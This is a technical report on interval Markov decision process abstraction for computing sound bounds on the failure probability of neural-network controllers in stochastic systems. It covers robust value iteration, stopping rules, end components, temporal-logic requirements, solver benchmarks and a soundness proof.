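# Interval MDP abstraction of neural policies and neural-controlled stochastic systems

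## Asking how likely a neural policy is to fail

Interval MDP abstraction computes a guaranteed bound on the probability that a system controlled by a neural network fails or reaches its goal. The system moves, partly at random, through a continuous space of states, such as positions, angles and speeds. Because there are infinitely many states to check, the method groups them into finitely many regions and bounds what the network and the system can do from each region. These bounds define an interval Markov decision process (interval MDP), a finite model whose transition probabilities lie within known intervals. Solving the model gives an upper bound on the true probability of failure, as long as the mathematical description of the system is correct. Researchers have applied this and closely related methods to balancing poles, cruise control, robot navigation and aircraft collision avoidance.

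In *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Bacci and Parker (2022) trained a small network, with two hidden layers of 64 units, to keep a pendulum upright. The pendulum is a pole that pivots around one end. At every time step the network receives the pole's angle and angular speed and outputs a probability for each of three actions: push left, push right or do nothing. The pole counts as lost once its angle and speed leave the range from which the pushes can still bring it back. It starts close to upright, with angle and speed each between −0.05 and 0.05. Bacci and Parker checked whether the probability of losing the pole within six steps stays below a chosen threshold from every one of those starting points. Their analysis gave an upper bound of 0.057, so the policy meets a threshold of one in ten.

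Most tools for verifying neural networks check only whether the network can output a bad action for some input in a given set. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) calls this step-wise verification and contrasts it with multi-step verification, which follows the policy and its environment over time. A policy can pass a step-wise check everywhere and still fail, because small errors compound over a long run. A step-wise check also requires someone to specify beforehand which outputs are bad. This is hard for the pendulum, because whether a push to the left is safe depends on where the pole goes next and on what the network does there.

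Asking only whether failure is possible is also not enough. *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (Katz, Julian et al., 2021) points out that such an analysis marks a system as unsafe even when the probability of reaching an unsafe state is extremely low. For example, the last layer of the pendulum network gives every action a probability above zero, so every sequence of six actions can occur, and the yes-or-no answer would be the same for a well-trained network as for an untrained one.

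### The question in exact terms

A state $s$ is the list of numbers that describes the system at one moment, and the state space $S$ is the set of all such lists. The policy, or controller, is the function $\pi$ that the network computes. It maps a state to an action or, as in the pendulum case, to probabilities over actions, where $\pi(s)(a)$ is the probability of action $a$ in state $s$. The environment model $E$ describes the physics by giving the state $E(s,a)$ that follows when the system takes action $a$ in state $s$. The set $S_0$ contains the start states, and $S_{\text{fail}}$ contains the failure states. The horizon $k$ is the number of time steps that the question covers.

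Policy and environment model together form a Markov process, a system in which the probabilities for the next state depend only on the present state and not on the path that led there. The probability of moving from $s$ to $s'$ in one step is

$$P(s,s') = \sum_{a \,:\, E(s,a)=s'} \pi(s)(a),$$

with a sum because different actions may lead to the same next state. This continuous-state process is the concrete system, the one about which the guarantee is wanted.

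A Markov decision process (MDP) also includes a choice in each state, which determines the probabilities of moving to each possible next state. The concrete system has no such choices because the network fixes the action in every state. In the finite model, choices represent what the analyst does not know about the exact state.

Write $p_k(s)$ for the probability that the system, starting in $s$, enters a failure state within $k$ steps. When each state has finitely many possible successors, a recursion defines it:

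$$p_k(s) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } s \in S_{\text{fail}} \\ 0 & \text{if } s \notin S_{\text{fail}} \text{ and } k = 0 \\ \sum_{s'} P(s,s')\, p_{k-1}(s') & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

A system that has failed stays failed, and one that runs out of steps without failing is safe. Otherwise, the failure probability is an average over the next states, each with one step fewer to go. Suppose every push has a 0.2 chance of happening twice, and a double push loses the pole both from the present state and from the state after a single push. Then $p_1(s) = 0.2$, and $p_2(s) = 0.2 \times 1 + 0.8 \times 0.2 = 0.36$.

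The verification question is whether $p_k(s) \le p_{\text{safe}}$ for every $s$ in $S_0$, where $p_{\text{safe}}$ is the threshold required for the application. One usually looks for an upper bound on the worst case, $\sup_{s \in S_0} p_k(s)$, and compares it with $p_{\text{safe}}$. For a system that should reach a goal, a goal set replaces the failure set, and one looks for a lower bound on the smallest probability of reaching it.

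### Three sources of chance

The network chooses its action deterministically, but a faulty actuator may skip the action or carry it out twice. *Probabilistic Guarantees for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bacci and Parker, 2020) studies such faults, and in its experiments each action happens twice with probability 0.2. The fault probabilities in this model depend only on the action, so they are the same in all states where the network picks the same action.

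The policy itself may randomise, as the pendulum network does. A randomised policy can perform better when only part of the state is observable, can balance several objectives, and is harder for an opponent to predict. But randomising complicates the analysis because the probabilities change from state to state.

The dynamics may be noisy, so that the same action in the same state can lead to different results. Sometimes there are only a few possible results. In an example from Katz and colleagues, the ground is slippery, so a move goes in the intended direction with probability 0.7 and in each of the three other directions with probability 0.1. Often the noise is continuous. *Formal Verification of Stochastic Systems with ReLU Neural Network Controllers* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) considers a robot whose motion receives a Gaussian (bell-curve) disturbance at every step, which leaves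 infinitely many possible next states.

### What a computer can and cannot calculate

The recursion is a routine calculation when there is one start state and each step has finitely many outcomes. The pendulum has at most three possible states after one step, nine after two and 729 after six. That is at most 1,093 states in total, including the start, and a computer can add up their probabilities quickly. Bacci and Parker noted in 2020 that the problem for a single start state reduces to a finite Markov chain.

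However, the pendulum's start box contains infinitely many points, each with its own tree of outcomes. Solving the tree for one point proves nothing about neighbouring points, because a slight change of angle can shift the network's probabilities or, if the policy is deterministic, change its action.

Continuous noise defeats the direct calculation even from one start state. The sum in the recursion becomes an expectation,

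$$p_k(s) = \mathbb{E}_{s' \sim T(\cdot \mid s)}\left[\, p_{k-1}(s') \,\right] \quad \text{for } s \notin S_{\text{fail}} \text{ and } k \ge 1,$$

where $T(\cdot \mid s)$ is the distribution of the next state under the policy. To evaluate it one must already have $p_{k-1}$ at every state the noise can reach, and each of those values is again an expectation over infinitely many states. Laurenti and Lahijanian (2023), in *A Unifying Perspective for Safety of Stochastic Systems*, note that the exact probability is generally out of reach even for simple linear systems.

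Simulation is the obvious way around this: run the system many times and count the failures. The technical name is statistical model checking. *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (2023) describes a version for neural policies in which the simulator consults the network for an action at each step. The outcome is an estimate with a statistical error. Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues (2024), in *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards*, set out how many runs a trustworthy estimate takes. By a classical inequality,

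$$N \ge \frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

runs are enough for an interval of half-width $\varepsilon$ that misses the true probability with a chance of at most $\delta$. An accuracy of ±0.01 with $\delta = 0.05$ takes 18,445 runs, and ±0.001 takes about 1.8 million. Budde and colleagues recommend a more efficient interval, which needs fewer runs. They also found that many existing tools use statistical methods that miss the true value more often than they promise.

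Simulation needs little memory, and $N$ does not depend on the number of state variables. But it estimates the failure probability from one start state, or the average over randomly drawn start states, and an average can hide rare start states from which the policy is likely to fail. If the pole always fell from one start state in a thousand, those states would add only 0.001 to the average, while the worst-case probability would be 1. Abstraction bounds the failure probability for all start states at once, and its result involves no $\delta$, but the bound may lie far above the true probability.

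### Replacing the system by a finite model

A region, or abstract state, is a set of concrete states, usually a box, that the analysis treats as a single state. An abstraction is a finite model whose states are regions. The states inside a region do not all behave alike, so the model must allow for anything any of them can do. In a simple example from Katz and colleagues, the network chooses "right" at some points in one region of the slippery world and "up" at others. Their model allows either action anywhere in the region, and the calculation uses whichever is worse.

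This deliberate excess is called over-approximation. It can combine behaviours that no single concrete state has, so the computed probability of failure may be above the true one but never below it, which makes it a sound upper bound. If this bound is below the threshold, the true probability is too. A bound above the threshold is inconclusive, because the system may be unsafe or the regions may be too large.

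Laurenti and Lahijanian use a small example without a neural network to show how much the size of the regions affects the guarantee. A point on a line starts between −0.25 and 0.25 and receives Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.1 at each step. It fails if it leaves the interval from −1 to 1 within ten steps. From the worst starting point, the true probability of staying safe is 0.9884, so the probability of failure is a little over 1 percent. With 20 regions of width 0.1, the method guarantees a safety probability of only about 0.75, so it cannot rule out a failure probability of 25 percent. With 100 regions of width 0.02, the guarantee rises to 0.975. Both bounds are sound, but the coarse one overstates the failure probability roughly twentyfold. The bounds are loose because the finite model records only which region the point is in, so each step of the calculation uses the worst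 position inside that region.

The whole procedure runs in five steps:

1. Partition the state space into regions, and count every region that touches the failure set as failed.
2. Bound the network: for each region, find the actions that the policy can choose there, or the limits between which its outputs lie.
3. Bound the transitions. Combining the limits on the network with the environment model and the noise gives a lower and an upper probability for moving from each region to each other region in one step.
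4. Solve the finite model with the recursion for $p_k$, applied to regions in place of states, always taking the worst probabilities that the intervals allow.
5. Refine: where the bound is too loose to be useful, split regions and repeat the earlier steps for the new ones.

The amount of computation depends mainly on the number of regions. A grid with 100 intervals per variable has 100 regions for the point on the line, 10,000 for the pendulum, which has two variables, and 100 million for a pole on a moving cart, which has four. Much of the research therefore aims to get a tight bound from few regions.

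### Where the method came from

Finite interval models of noisy control systems are older than neural policies. Samari, Abate and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems*, credit the interval MDP to Givan and colleagues, who published it in 2000. By 2015 the main parts of the procedure had been developed for systems without a neural network. Lahijanian, Andersson and Belta (2015), in *Formal Verification and Synthesis for Discrete-Time Stochastic Systems*, converted a continuous system with noise into an interval model and sorted its regions into those that definitely, possibly or never meet a requirement. They then refined the regions that caused the widest gaps between the lower and upper probabilities. One of their sample questions was the pendulum question for a system without a network: whether the probability of reaching a bad state in fewer than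 ten steps exceeds 0.01.

Neural policies lacked a counterpart to the second step, a reliable way to bound a network's outputs across a whole region. Research on verifying neural networks, much of it about image classifiers, provided the tools. In 2020 Bacci and Parker combined the two lines of work for policies with faulty actuators, using an ordinary MDP as the finite model. In 2021 Katz and colleagues analysed networks for aircraft collision avoidance, and Sun and colleagues studied a robot under Gaussian noise. Interval MDPs for randomised policies followed in 2022. In the same year, *Formal Control Synthesis for Stochastic Neural Network Dynamic Models* (Adams, Lahijanian and Laurenti, 2022) used networks with up to five hidden layers to model the system's dynamics rather than the policy, and used the interval MDP to find a good control strategy.

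Scale remains the main obstacle to multi-step verification, according to a 2026 survey by Marzari and colleagues. They also report that the field has no standard benchmarks for these problems, so bounds and running times from different studies are seldom directly comparable.

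## Interval Markov decision processes and how they are solved

An interval MDP has a finite set $Q$ of states and, in each state $q$, a finite set $C(q)$ of choices. For every choice $c$ and every possible next state $q'$ it gives a lower bound $\underline{P}(q,c,q')$ and an upper bound $\overline{P}(q,c,q')$ on the probability of moving there in one step. In an abstraction, each state $q$ stands for a region of the concrete system. Real probabilities add up to one, and the bounds must leave room for that:

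$$\sum_{q'} \underline{P}(q,c,q') \;\le\; 1 \;\le\; \sum_{q'} \overline{P}(q,c,q').$$

The ambiguity set contains every distribution $p$ over next states that respects the bounds:

$$\Gamma(q,c) = \Big\{\, p \;:\; \underline{P}(q,c,q') \le p(q') \le \overline{P}(q,c,q') \text{ for all } q', \;\; \sum_{q'} p(q') = 1 \Big\}.$$

Mathiesen, Lahijanian and Laurenti (2024) use this definition in *IntervalMDP.jl*, which describes a solver of the same name.

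If the lower and upper bounds coincide everywhere, the model is an ordinary MDP. If every state has only one choice, it is an interval Markov chain, and only the transition probabilities are left undetermined. The uncertain MDP, also called a robust MDP, generalizes the interval MDP by allowing $\Gamma(q,c)$ to be any set of distributions, such as all distributions within a certain distance of an estimate. *Beyond Interval MDPs* (Gracia and Lahijanian, 2025) treats the interval MDP as one member of this family, alongside multi-interval and set-valued models that describe the same system more tightly.

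### Choices and adversary

In an interval MDP, a strategy selects a choice in each state, and an adversary selects a distribution from the ambiguity set for each state and choice. This report uses "policy" only for the neural network. The adversary's selection for one state and choice does not restrict its selections elsewhere. Fixing both the strategy and the adversary gives an ordinary finite Markov chain with a single failure probability. The strategy and the adversary can each maximize or minimize that probability, which gives four quantities.

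| Strategy | Adversary | Use of the result |
|---|---|---|
| maximises failure | maximises failure | upper bound on the failure probability of a fixed network |
| minimises failure | minimises failure | lower bound on it, if only regions wholly inside the failure set count as failed |
| minimises failure | maximises failure | failure probability that a designer can guarantee not to exceed, when the choices are real control actions |
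| maximises failure | minimises failure | no bound for a fixed network, though Bacci and Parker suggest it as a guide to refinement |

For a fixed network, both the choices and the probability intervals represent what the analyst does not know. In the interval MDPs that Bacci and Parker build for randomised policies, each choice stands for one part of a region, and the analyst does not know which part the system is in. An upper bound on the failure probability must therefore maximise over both the choices and the probabilities within the intervals. When the choices are actions that a designer can still select, the adversary controls only the probabilities. If the aim is to reach a goal rather than avoid failure, the designer selects actions to maximise the probability of reaching it, and the adversary selects probabilities to minimise it.

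The names of software settings can be misleading. In IntervalMDP.jl, "pessimistic" means that the adversary minimises the probability of reaching the target set, and "optimistic" means that it maximises it. If the target is the failure set, the upper bound on the probability of failure therefore requires the optimistic setting. The same calculation is called "cooperative" in the model checker Storm, because the strategy and the adversary both maximise the probability.

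Small intervals on the transition probabilities can change the result a lot. *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (Volk, Heck and colleagues, 2026) analyses a children's board game in which the players try to pick all the fruit before a raven reaches the orchard. With a fair die, the best strategy wins with probability 0.6314. If each face can have any probability between 5/36 and 7/36 instead of exactly 1/6, the best strategy wins with probability 0.7961 when the probabilities are chosen to help the players and 0.4315 when they are chosen to hurt them. A game lasts more than 20 rounds on average, and the probabilities can be chosen again at every throw.

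### Robust value iteration

The solution method is the recursion for $p_k$ from the previous section with the two layers added. Let $V_k(q)$ be the highest probability of entering a failure state within $k$ steps from $q$. Then $V_k(q) = 1$ in every failure state, $V_0(q) = 0$ in every other state, and for $k \ge 1$

$$V_k(q) = \max_{c \in C(q)} \; \max_{p \in \Gamma(q,c)} \; \sum_{q'} p(q')\, V_{k-1}(q') \qquad \text{for } q \notin Q_{\text{fail}}.$$

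This is the robust Bellman equation. Replacing one or both maxima with minima gives the other three quantities. A computer starts with $V_0$ and applies the equation to every state once per time step.

The maximum over $c$ is a comparison of finitely many numbers. The maximum over $p$ ranges over infinitely many distributions, but it is a linear program: a weighted sum to maximise under linear constraints. A general-purpose solver can handle it, and so can a much faster method based on sorting, which Mathiesen and colleagues trace to Givan and colleagues' paper of 2000:

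1. Sort the possible next states by their value $V_{k-1}$, highest first.
2. Give each of them its lower bound. The probability still to hand out is one minus the sum of the lower bounds.
3. Go down the list and raise each state to its upper bound, until nothing is left.

Sorting in the opposite order gives the minimum. Suppose a region has three successors, with failure probabilities 1, 0.4 and 0. The lower bounds in the table below add up to 0.6, which leaves 0.4 of the probability mass to distribute.

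| Value of successor | Interval | Worst case | Best case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | [0.1, 0.3] | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| 0.4 | [0.2, 0.6] | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| 0 | [0.3, 0.6] | 0.3 | 0.6 |

In the worst case, the successor with value 1 receives an extra 0.2 of probability, which brings it to its upper bound. The other 0.2 goes to the successor with value 0.4, so the failure probability is $0.3 \times 1 + 0.4 \times 0.4 = 0.46$. In the best case, the harmless successor receives an extra 0.3 and the successor with value 0.4 receives an extra 0.1, so the failure probability is $0.1 \times 1 + 0.3 \times 0.4 = 0.22$.

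Multiplying each value by its upper probability bound and adding the results gives $0.3 + 0.24 + 0 = 0.54$. This is still an upper bound on the expected value, but no distribution attains it because the three probability bounds add up to 1.5. The excess would also compound from step to step.

The sorting method is exact. If a successor's probability is below its upper bound and a lower-valued successor's probability is above its lower bound, moving a small probability $\varepsilon$ from the second to the first raises the sum by $\varepsilon$ times the difference of their values. The maximum is therefore a distribution that allows no such move, which is what the three steps produce. The order depends only on $V_{k-1}$, so one sort per time step is enough for all regions and choices.

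The adversary's options form a polytope, a many-sided body, and only its corners need to be checked. Bahmani, Paul and colleagues (2026) point out in *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes* that the number of corners can grow exponentially. With 21 successors, each with a probability between 1/42 and 3/42, there are already 3,879,876 corners. Sorting finds the right corner without checking them all.

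### Horizons without an end

For a horizon of $k$ steps, $k$ rounds of the recursion compute the values with only rounding error. For requirements with no deadline, such as never hitting an obstacle or eventually reaching a goal, the values $V_k$ rise towards a limit, and the recursion needs a stopping rule.

The calculation usually stops once no value changes by more than some small $\varepsilon$, often one in a million. Suppose that at each step the system stays in a region with probability 0.999999, fails with probability 0.0000005, and becomes permanently safe with probability 0.0000005. The first round changes the value by 0.0000005, which is less than $\varepsilon$, so the calculation stops and returns a failure probability of 0.0000005. The true value is 0.5. Because $V_k$ approaches the worst case from below, stopping early gives a number that is too low to be an upper bound on the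 failure probability.

Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft (2024) report in *Solving Robust Markov Decision Processes* that the model checker PRISM and IntervalMDP.jl both relied on such a rule at the time. On the models they tested, PRISM's answers agreed with their own guaranteed ones, so the rule often works, but it can fail without warning. Rounding is another concern. *A Formally Verified IEEE 754 Floating-Point Implementation of Interval Iteration for MDPs* (2025) uses a proof assistant to check the correctness of a solver for ordinary MDPs, including the direction of every rounding.

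Discounted problems do not have this difficulty. Each step in them is weighted by a factor $\gamma$ below one relative to the step before, whereas the probability of ever failing has no such factor. The error after $t$ rounds is then at most $\gamma^t$ times the initial error, as *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) sets out for ordinary MDPs. With $\gamma = 0.95$ and an initial error of one, 270 rounds bring the error below one millionth.

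For unbounded horizons, interval iteration adds a second calculation that approaches the worst case from above. It starts with the value 1 in every state from which failure is possible and applies the same equation. The true worst case always lies between the two sequences, and the calculation stops when the gap is small enough. Running the second sequence roughly doubles the work. Wooding and Lavaei (2024) built interval iteration into *IMPaCT*, a tool that both constructs and solves interval MDPs. Each value in the upper sequence is a sound upper bound even without the lower sequence, so the analyst can stop as soon as it drops below the required threshold.

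However, the upper sequence can get stuck above the true value. Suppose the system can either stay in a region or leave it and fail with probability 0.3. The highest failure probability is 0.3, but the upper sequence starts at 1 and remains there, because the choice to stay always gives the region its own previous value. A set of states in which the system can remain indefinitely is called an end component. The standard fix merges each end component into a single state and deletes the choices that stay inside it. Meggendorfer and colleagues extended this fix from ordinary MDPs to robust ones, under a condition on the lower bounds that is explained in the next part.

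Wooding and Lavaei describe a workaround for when the two sequences do not meet. They count how many rounds each sequence takes to settle, then run ordinary value iteration for the larger number of rounds. This makes a good answer likely but does not guarantee one, because "settled" again means only that the values have almost stopped changing.

An unbounded horizon can also make safety probabilities uninformative. If the noise can push the system out of its safe set from anywhere with at least some fixed positive probability, the probability of staying safe forever is zero. Wooding and Lavaei note that safety calculations over an unbounded horizon often give bounds that are both 0, or a lower bound of 0 and an upper bound of 1.

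### What a lower bound of zero changes

When an interval's lower bound is 0, as in [0, 0.5], the adversary can remove the transition. For example, if the system moves from a region to the goal with a probability between 0 and 0.5 at each step and otherwise stays where it is, the adversary picks 0 and the system never reaches the goal. Raising the lower bound to 0.01 has little effect on a short horizon, where the guaranteed probability of reaching the goal within five steps rises from 0 to about 0.05. But the guarantee rises to at least 0.63 within 100 steps and to 1 on an unbounded horizon.

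Bahmani and colleagues call an interval MDP stable if every interval either starts above zero or is exactly zero. The adversary can then change how likely a transition is, but not whether it is possible. An unstable model has at least one interval that starts at zero and ends above it. Bacci and Parker's definition allows only stable models. PRISM had the same restriction in 2024, according to Meggendorfer and colleagues.

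Merging end components relies on stability. In an unstable model, the adversary can trap the system in one part of an end component, so its states may have different values that a single merged state can't represent. Meggendorfer and colleagues still obtain guaranteed lower and upper bounds for such models when the strategy maximises a total reward and the adversary minimises it. When the strategy minimises and the adversary maximises, their method may have to list every set of transitions that the adversary could leave in place, and the number of these sets grows exponentially.

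Bahmani and colleagues instead make the two sequences converge by multiplying the upper one by a factor slightly below one in each round. Their calculation always stops, and its result never exceeds the probability that the strategy can guarantee. The result is therefore a safe lower bound on the probability of reaching a goal, but the method is unsuitable for computing an upper bound on the probability of failure.

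### An adversary that has to commit

So far the adversary could pick new probabilities at every step. Another rule requires it to keep the same probabilities whenever the system returns to the same state. Under this rule, an interval MDP is a set of ordinary MDPs, one of which is the true one.

On a finite horizon, an adversary that can change its choice at each step can cause a higher failure probability than one that must keep the same choice. Suppose that from region A, the system fails with probability 0.2 at each step, and the adversary can divide the remaining 0.8 in any proportion between staying in A and moving to region B. From B, the system fails at the next step with probability 0.5 and otherwise stays safe permanently. With three steps left, the worst plan is to stay in A on the first step, which exposes the system to the 0.2 risk again, and move to B on the second. This gives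 a failure probability of 0.68, while an adversary that must commit to one division can reach only about 0.61.

On an unbounded horizon, both kinds of adversary in this example reach the value 1 by always staying in A. Meggendorfer and colleagues prove that, in any interval model with no deadline and a total-reward objective, the adversary can achieve the worst case with a fixed choice in each state. Volk and colleagues state the same for the probability of eventually reaching a target.

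The freely changing adversary suits an abstraction with a finite horizon because a system that returns to a region usually reaches a different point in it, where the probabilities may differ. With a committed adversary, the computed bound could fall below the true failure probability. A committed adversary makes sense when the interval represents a single unknown number, such as the failure rate of a particular actuator. Even then, the recursion with a freely changing adversary remains sound, though its bound is looser.

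### Requirements with memory

Reaching a goal or avoiding a failure depends only on which states the system visits. Other requirements depend on the order of events, such as a robot having to visit a charging station before it enters the goal. Engineers write these requirements in linear temporal logic (LTL), a formal language with operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until". A program translates the formula into an automaton, a finite-state machine that takes the labels of the visited regions as input and stores the part of the history that the requirement depends on. The robot example needs only four memory states: not yet charged, charged, finished, and rule broken.

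The next step is to pair every region with every memory state. The resulting product is also an interval MDP, in which each move between regions keeps its interval and the memory state changes according to the label just read. Meeting the requirement now means reaching a "finished" state. An abstraction with 10,000 regions becomes a product with up to 40,000 states.

Requirements about endless behaviour, such as returning to the charging station again and again, are harder because no finite part of a run settles them. Their automata often have to guess. Suppose the robot must eventually stay forever in room A or in room B, and the automaton must commit once, at any time, to one of the two rooms. The robot starts in A, may move to B, and cannot go back, so every run meets the requirement. But if the move has the interval [0, 1], the adversary can keep the robot in A until the automaton commits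 to A, and then send the robot to B. The automaton then either commits to the wrong room or never commits, so the product gives a guaranteed probability of 0, although the true one is 1. With an interval of [0.1, 1], the robot is certain to end up in B, and the automaton can wait until it does before committing.

Bahmani and colleagues prove that this distinction holds in general. For stable interval MDPs, the guessing automata that work for ordinary MDPs also give correct results. Unstable models need automata whose guesses still work when an opponent can react to them, as in a game, and these automata may be exponentially larger. Bahmani and colleagues also show that, for stable models, the whole problem reduces to reaching a set of states from which success is certain. This reduction fails for unstable models. In one of their examples, the best strategy succeeds with probability 2/3, but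 no strategy can guarantee reaching those states with a probability above 1/3.

They tested the approach on stable abstractions of a drone and a spacecraft, with up to 7,200 states in one case and 14.9 million transitions in the other. Besides value iteration, they used a method that computes the best strategy against fixed adversary probabilities, then uses the sorting method to find worse probabilities for that strategy's values, and repeats. On a model with 1,600 states, this method converged in about five rounds. Each round takes longer than a round of value iteration, so the total times were similar, but the alternating method's result is exact apart from rounding.

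### Solvers and their running times

According to *Temporal Logic Control of Nonlinear Stochastic Systems with Online Performance Optimization* (2026), the general-purpose probabilistic model checkers PRISM and Storm both implement robust value iteration for interval MDPs. Bacci and Parker solved their models with an extension of PRISM. Storm can be called from Python. Volk and colleagues describe Storm's support for interval models as still in active development.

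Mathiesen and colleagues compared solvers on 35 models from the literature, each over 200 time steps. The largest had 42,634 states and 48 million transitions. On a four-core desktop computer, the older program bmdp-tool took 6,865 seconds and PRISM took 1,235. IntervalMDP.jl took 372 seconds on the same processor and 30 on a graphics card, which can update many states at once. For models with fewer than about 25,000 transitions, the graphics card was slower because starting it up took longer than the calculation. Memory also limits model size, and the largest model took up 4.9 gigabytes in IntervalMDP.jl and 6.3 in PRISM.

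These times are for a fixed horizon. For unbounded horizons, Meggendorfer and colleagues measured how much time a guaranteed stopping rule adds. Their prototype computed upper and lower bounds to within one in a million. It took 88 seconds on a model with 217,155 states, while PRISM took 40 seconds without a guarantee. On a model with 46,878 states, the prototype took 78 seconds and PRISM took 111. A reliable answer therefore takes little extra time on models of this size, at least when the lower bounds are above zero.

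The method for the inner problem matters far more. Wooding and Lavaei used sorting to solve a vehicle model with 7,938 regions and 30 control inputs in 241 seconds, while a general linear-programming solver had not finished after three hours. Using their graphics card was slower in this case, at 490 seconds.

Running time grows with the number of transitions, and in an abstraction with widespread noise almost every region can lead to almost every other. On a large server, IMPaCT took about 28 minutes to build the model of a system with 14 variables and another 68 seconds to solve it. This was feasible only because each variable was divided into two intervals, giving 16,384 regions. A building model with seven variables and 107,163 regions has up to 11.5 billion transitions. On the same server, IMPaCT built this model in about three and a half hours but had not solved it after 24 hours.

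## When a bound on the abstraction holds for the real system

Robust value iteration gives the highest failure probability in the interval MDP. Using that number as a guarantee for the concrete system requires a theorem that connects the interval MDP to the system. Bacci and Parker proved one in 2020 for policies with faulty actuators and another in 2022 for randomised policies. Both theorems hold only if the analyst meets a few conditions when building the model.

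### The conditions

In the construction from 2022, the analyst divides each region $q$ into parts and gives the interval MDP one choice $c$ for each part $q_c$. For every part and every action $a$, the analyst computes a successor region $\hat{E}(q_c,a)$ and two limits, $\underline{\pi}(q_c,a)$ and $\overline{\pi}(q_c,a)$, on the probability that the network picks $a$. The interval for moving from $q$ to $q'$ adds up the limits of all actions that lead to $q'$:

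$$\underline{P}(q,c,q') = \sum_{a \,:\, \hat{E}(q_c,a)=q'} \underline{\pi}(q_c,a), \qquad \overline{P}(q,c,q') = \sum_{a \,:\, \hat{E}(q_c,a)=q'} \overline{\pi}(q_c,a).$$

(An upper end above one can be cut to one.) The upper bound on the failure probability is sound if the following hold:

1. Start coverage: every start state lies in at least one start region.
2. Part coverage: every state in a region lies in at least one of its parts.
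3. Successor containment: for every state $s$ in $q_c$ and every action $a$, the next state $E(s,a)$ lies in $\hat{E}(q_c,a)$.
4. Probability containment: for every state $s$ in $q_c$ and every action $a$, $\underline{\pi}(q_c,a) \le \pi(s)(a) \le \overline{\pi}(q_c,a)$.
5. Failure labelling: a region counts as failed if any state in it is a failure state.

Samples alone cannot establish probability containment, because the most extreme probability may occur at a point that was not sampled. Bacci and Parker run the network at 1,000 points in a region to decide whether and where to split it, but they compute the probability limits by optimising over the whole region before accepting it.

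### The proof

The claim, proved by induction on $k$, is that $p_k(s) \le V_k(q)$ for every horizon $k$, region $q$ and state $s$ in $q$. As before, $p_k(s)$ is the true failure probability, and $V_k(q)$ is the maximum over both the choices and the adversary's probabilities.

For $k = 0$, if $s$ is a failure state, the true probability is 1 and failure labelling makes $q$ a failed region, so $V_0(q) = 1$ as well. Otherwise, the true probability is 0, which cannot exceed $V_0(q)$.

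Now assume the claim for $k-1$ steps. If $q$ counts as failed, $V_k(q) = 1$ and there is nothing left to prove. If it does not, failure labelling guarantees that $s$ is not a failure state, so the true probability is an average over the network's actions:

$$p_k(s) = \sum_{a} \pi(s)(a)\, p_{k-1}(E(s,a)).$$

By part coverage, some part $q_c$ contains $s$. By successor containment, each next state $E(s,a)$ lies in $\hat{E}(q_c,a)$, so the claim for $k-1$ steps applies to it. Grouping the actions by the region they lead to gives

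$$p_k(s) \;\le\; \sum_{a} \pi(s)(a)\, V_{k-1}(\hat{E}(q_c,a)) \;=\; \sum_{q'} p^*(q')\, V_{k-1}(q'), \qquad p^*(q') = \sum_{a \,:\, \hat{E}(q_c,a)=q'} \pi(s)(a).$$

Every $p^*(q')$ lies in its interval by probability containment, and the values sum to one because the network's probabilities do. The distribution $p^*$ is therefore in the ambiguity set $\Gamma(q,c)$, and the adversary could pick it. Since $V_k(q)$ is the maximum over all the adversary's choices, it is at least this sum, which completes the induction. Start coverage extends the bound to all start states, so the worst true failure probability is at most the largest $V_k(q)$ among the start regions.

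For example, suppose that in some part of a region the network pushes left with probability between 0.6 and 0.8 and otherwise pushes right. The left successor region has the value 0.1 and the right one 0.5. The worst case is a left probability of 0.6, which gives $0.6 \times 0.1 + 0.4 \times 0.5 = 0.26$. From a state where the network pushes left with probability 0.7, the true failure probability is at most $0.7 \times 0.1 + 0.3 \times 0.5 = 0.22$.

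Bacci and Parker's 2022 proof needs a small correction. It has the adversary choose the upper end of every transition's interval, but these values usually sum to more than one, in which case they are not a probability distribution. The proof works if the adversary chooses the true probabilities $p^*$ instead, which are always allowed. These probabilities vary between the states of a region, so the induction above compares $p_k(s)$ with the maximum $V_k(q)$ rather than with the value under one fixed adversary.

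The theorem bounds each start region separately. Bacci and Parker (2020) use this to identify safe start states. They certify every start region whose bound is below the threshold, even if other regions are not certified. The certified set may leave out safe states, but it never includes an unsafe one.

### Unfolding the model or fixing the regions first

The proof does not require the regions to be disjoint or to cover the state space, so Bacci and Parker generate them by unfolding the system forward. They begin with the start regions, compute the successor region for each part and action, add each result as a new abstract state, and continue for $k$ steps. The unfolding covers only states that the abstraction can reach, and each action from each part leads to exactly one region.

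The number of regions can grow exponentially with the horizon. With three actions and two parts per region, each region has six successors, so there are 55,987 regions in total after six steps. The pendulum model had 16,695 abstract states after six steps and took 69 minutes to build and solve. Bacci and Parker used horizons of 6 to 20 steps, which they report were typically the longest they could check within three hours.

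Merging regions slows the growth of the abstraction. If a new successor region lies inside an older one, the transition can lead to the older region instead. This preserves successor containment because the older region also contains every possible next state. The older region must have been unfolded for at least as many steps as remain, which holds if the analyst builds the model one time step at a time.

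But the older region may also contain dangerous states that the system cannot reach at that point. In one benchmark, a network controls a paddle that must keep a ball bouncing for 20 steps. With rectangular regions and a large set of start states, merging cut the time from 91 minutes to 30 but raised the bound on the failure probability from 0.006 to 0.63. Octagonal regions gave a bound of 0 with or without merging. For the pendulum, merging left the bound at 0.057 and saved no time.

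The alternative is to fix the regions in advance by dividing the state space into cells. Adams and colleagues do this for systems with Gaussian noise, which has infinitely many outcomes, so an unfolding cannot give each outcome its own successor region. Their method needs bounds for every pair of cells under every action. Their largest example, with five state variables, ended with about 15,000 cells, or about 225 million pairs per action. The calculation, including refinement, took about two hours, and an hour and a half of that was spent building the models.

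Once built, a fixed partition can be reused for all start states and horizons. It also works for requirements that depend on the system's history, provided each cell lies entirely inside or entirely outside every labelled area, such as a charging station. In an unfolding, a region may lie partly inside and partly outside the charging station, and then it is unclear whether the system has charged.

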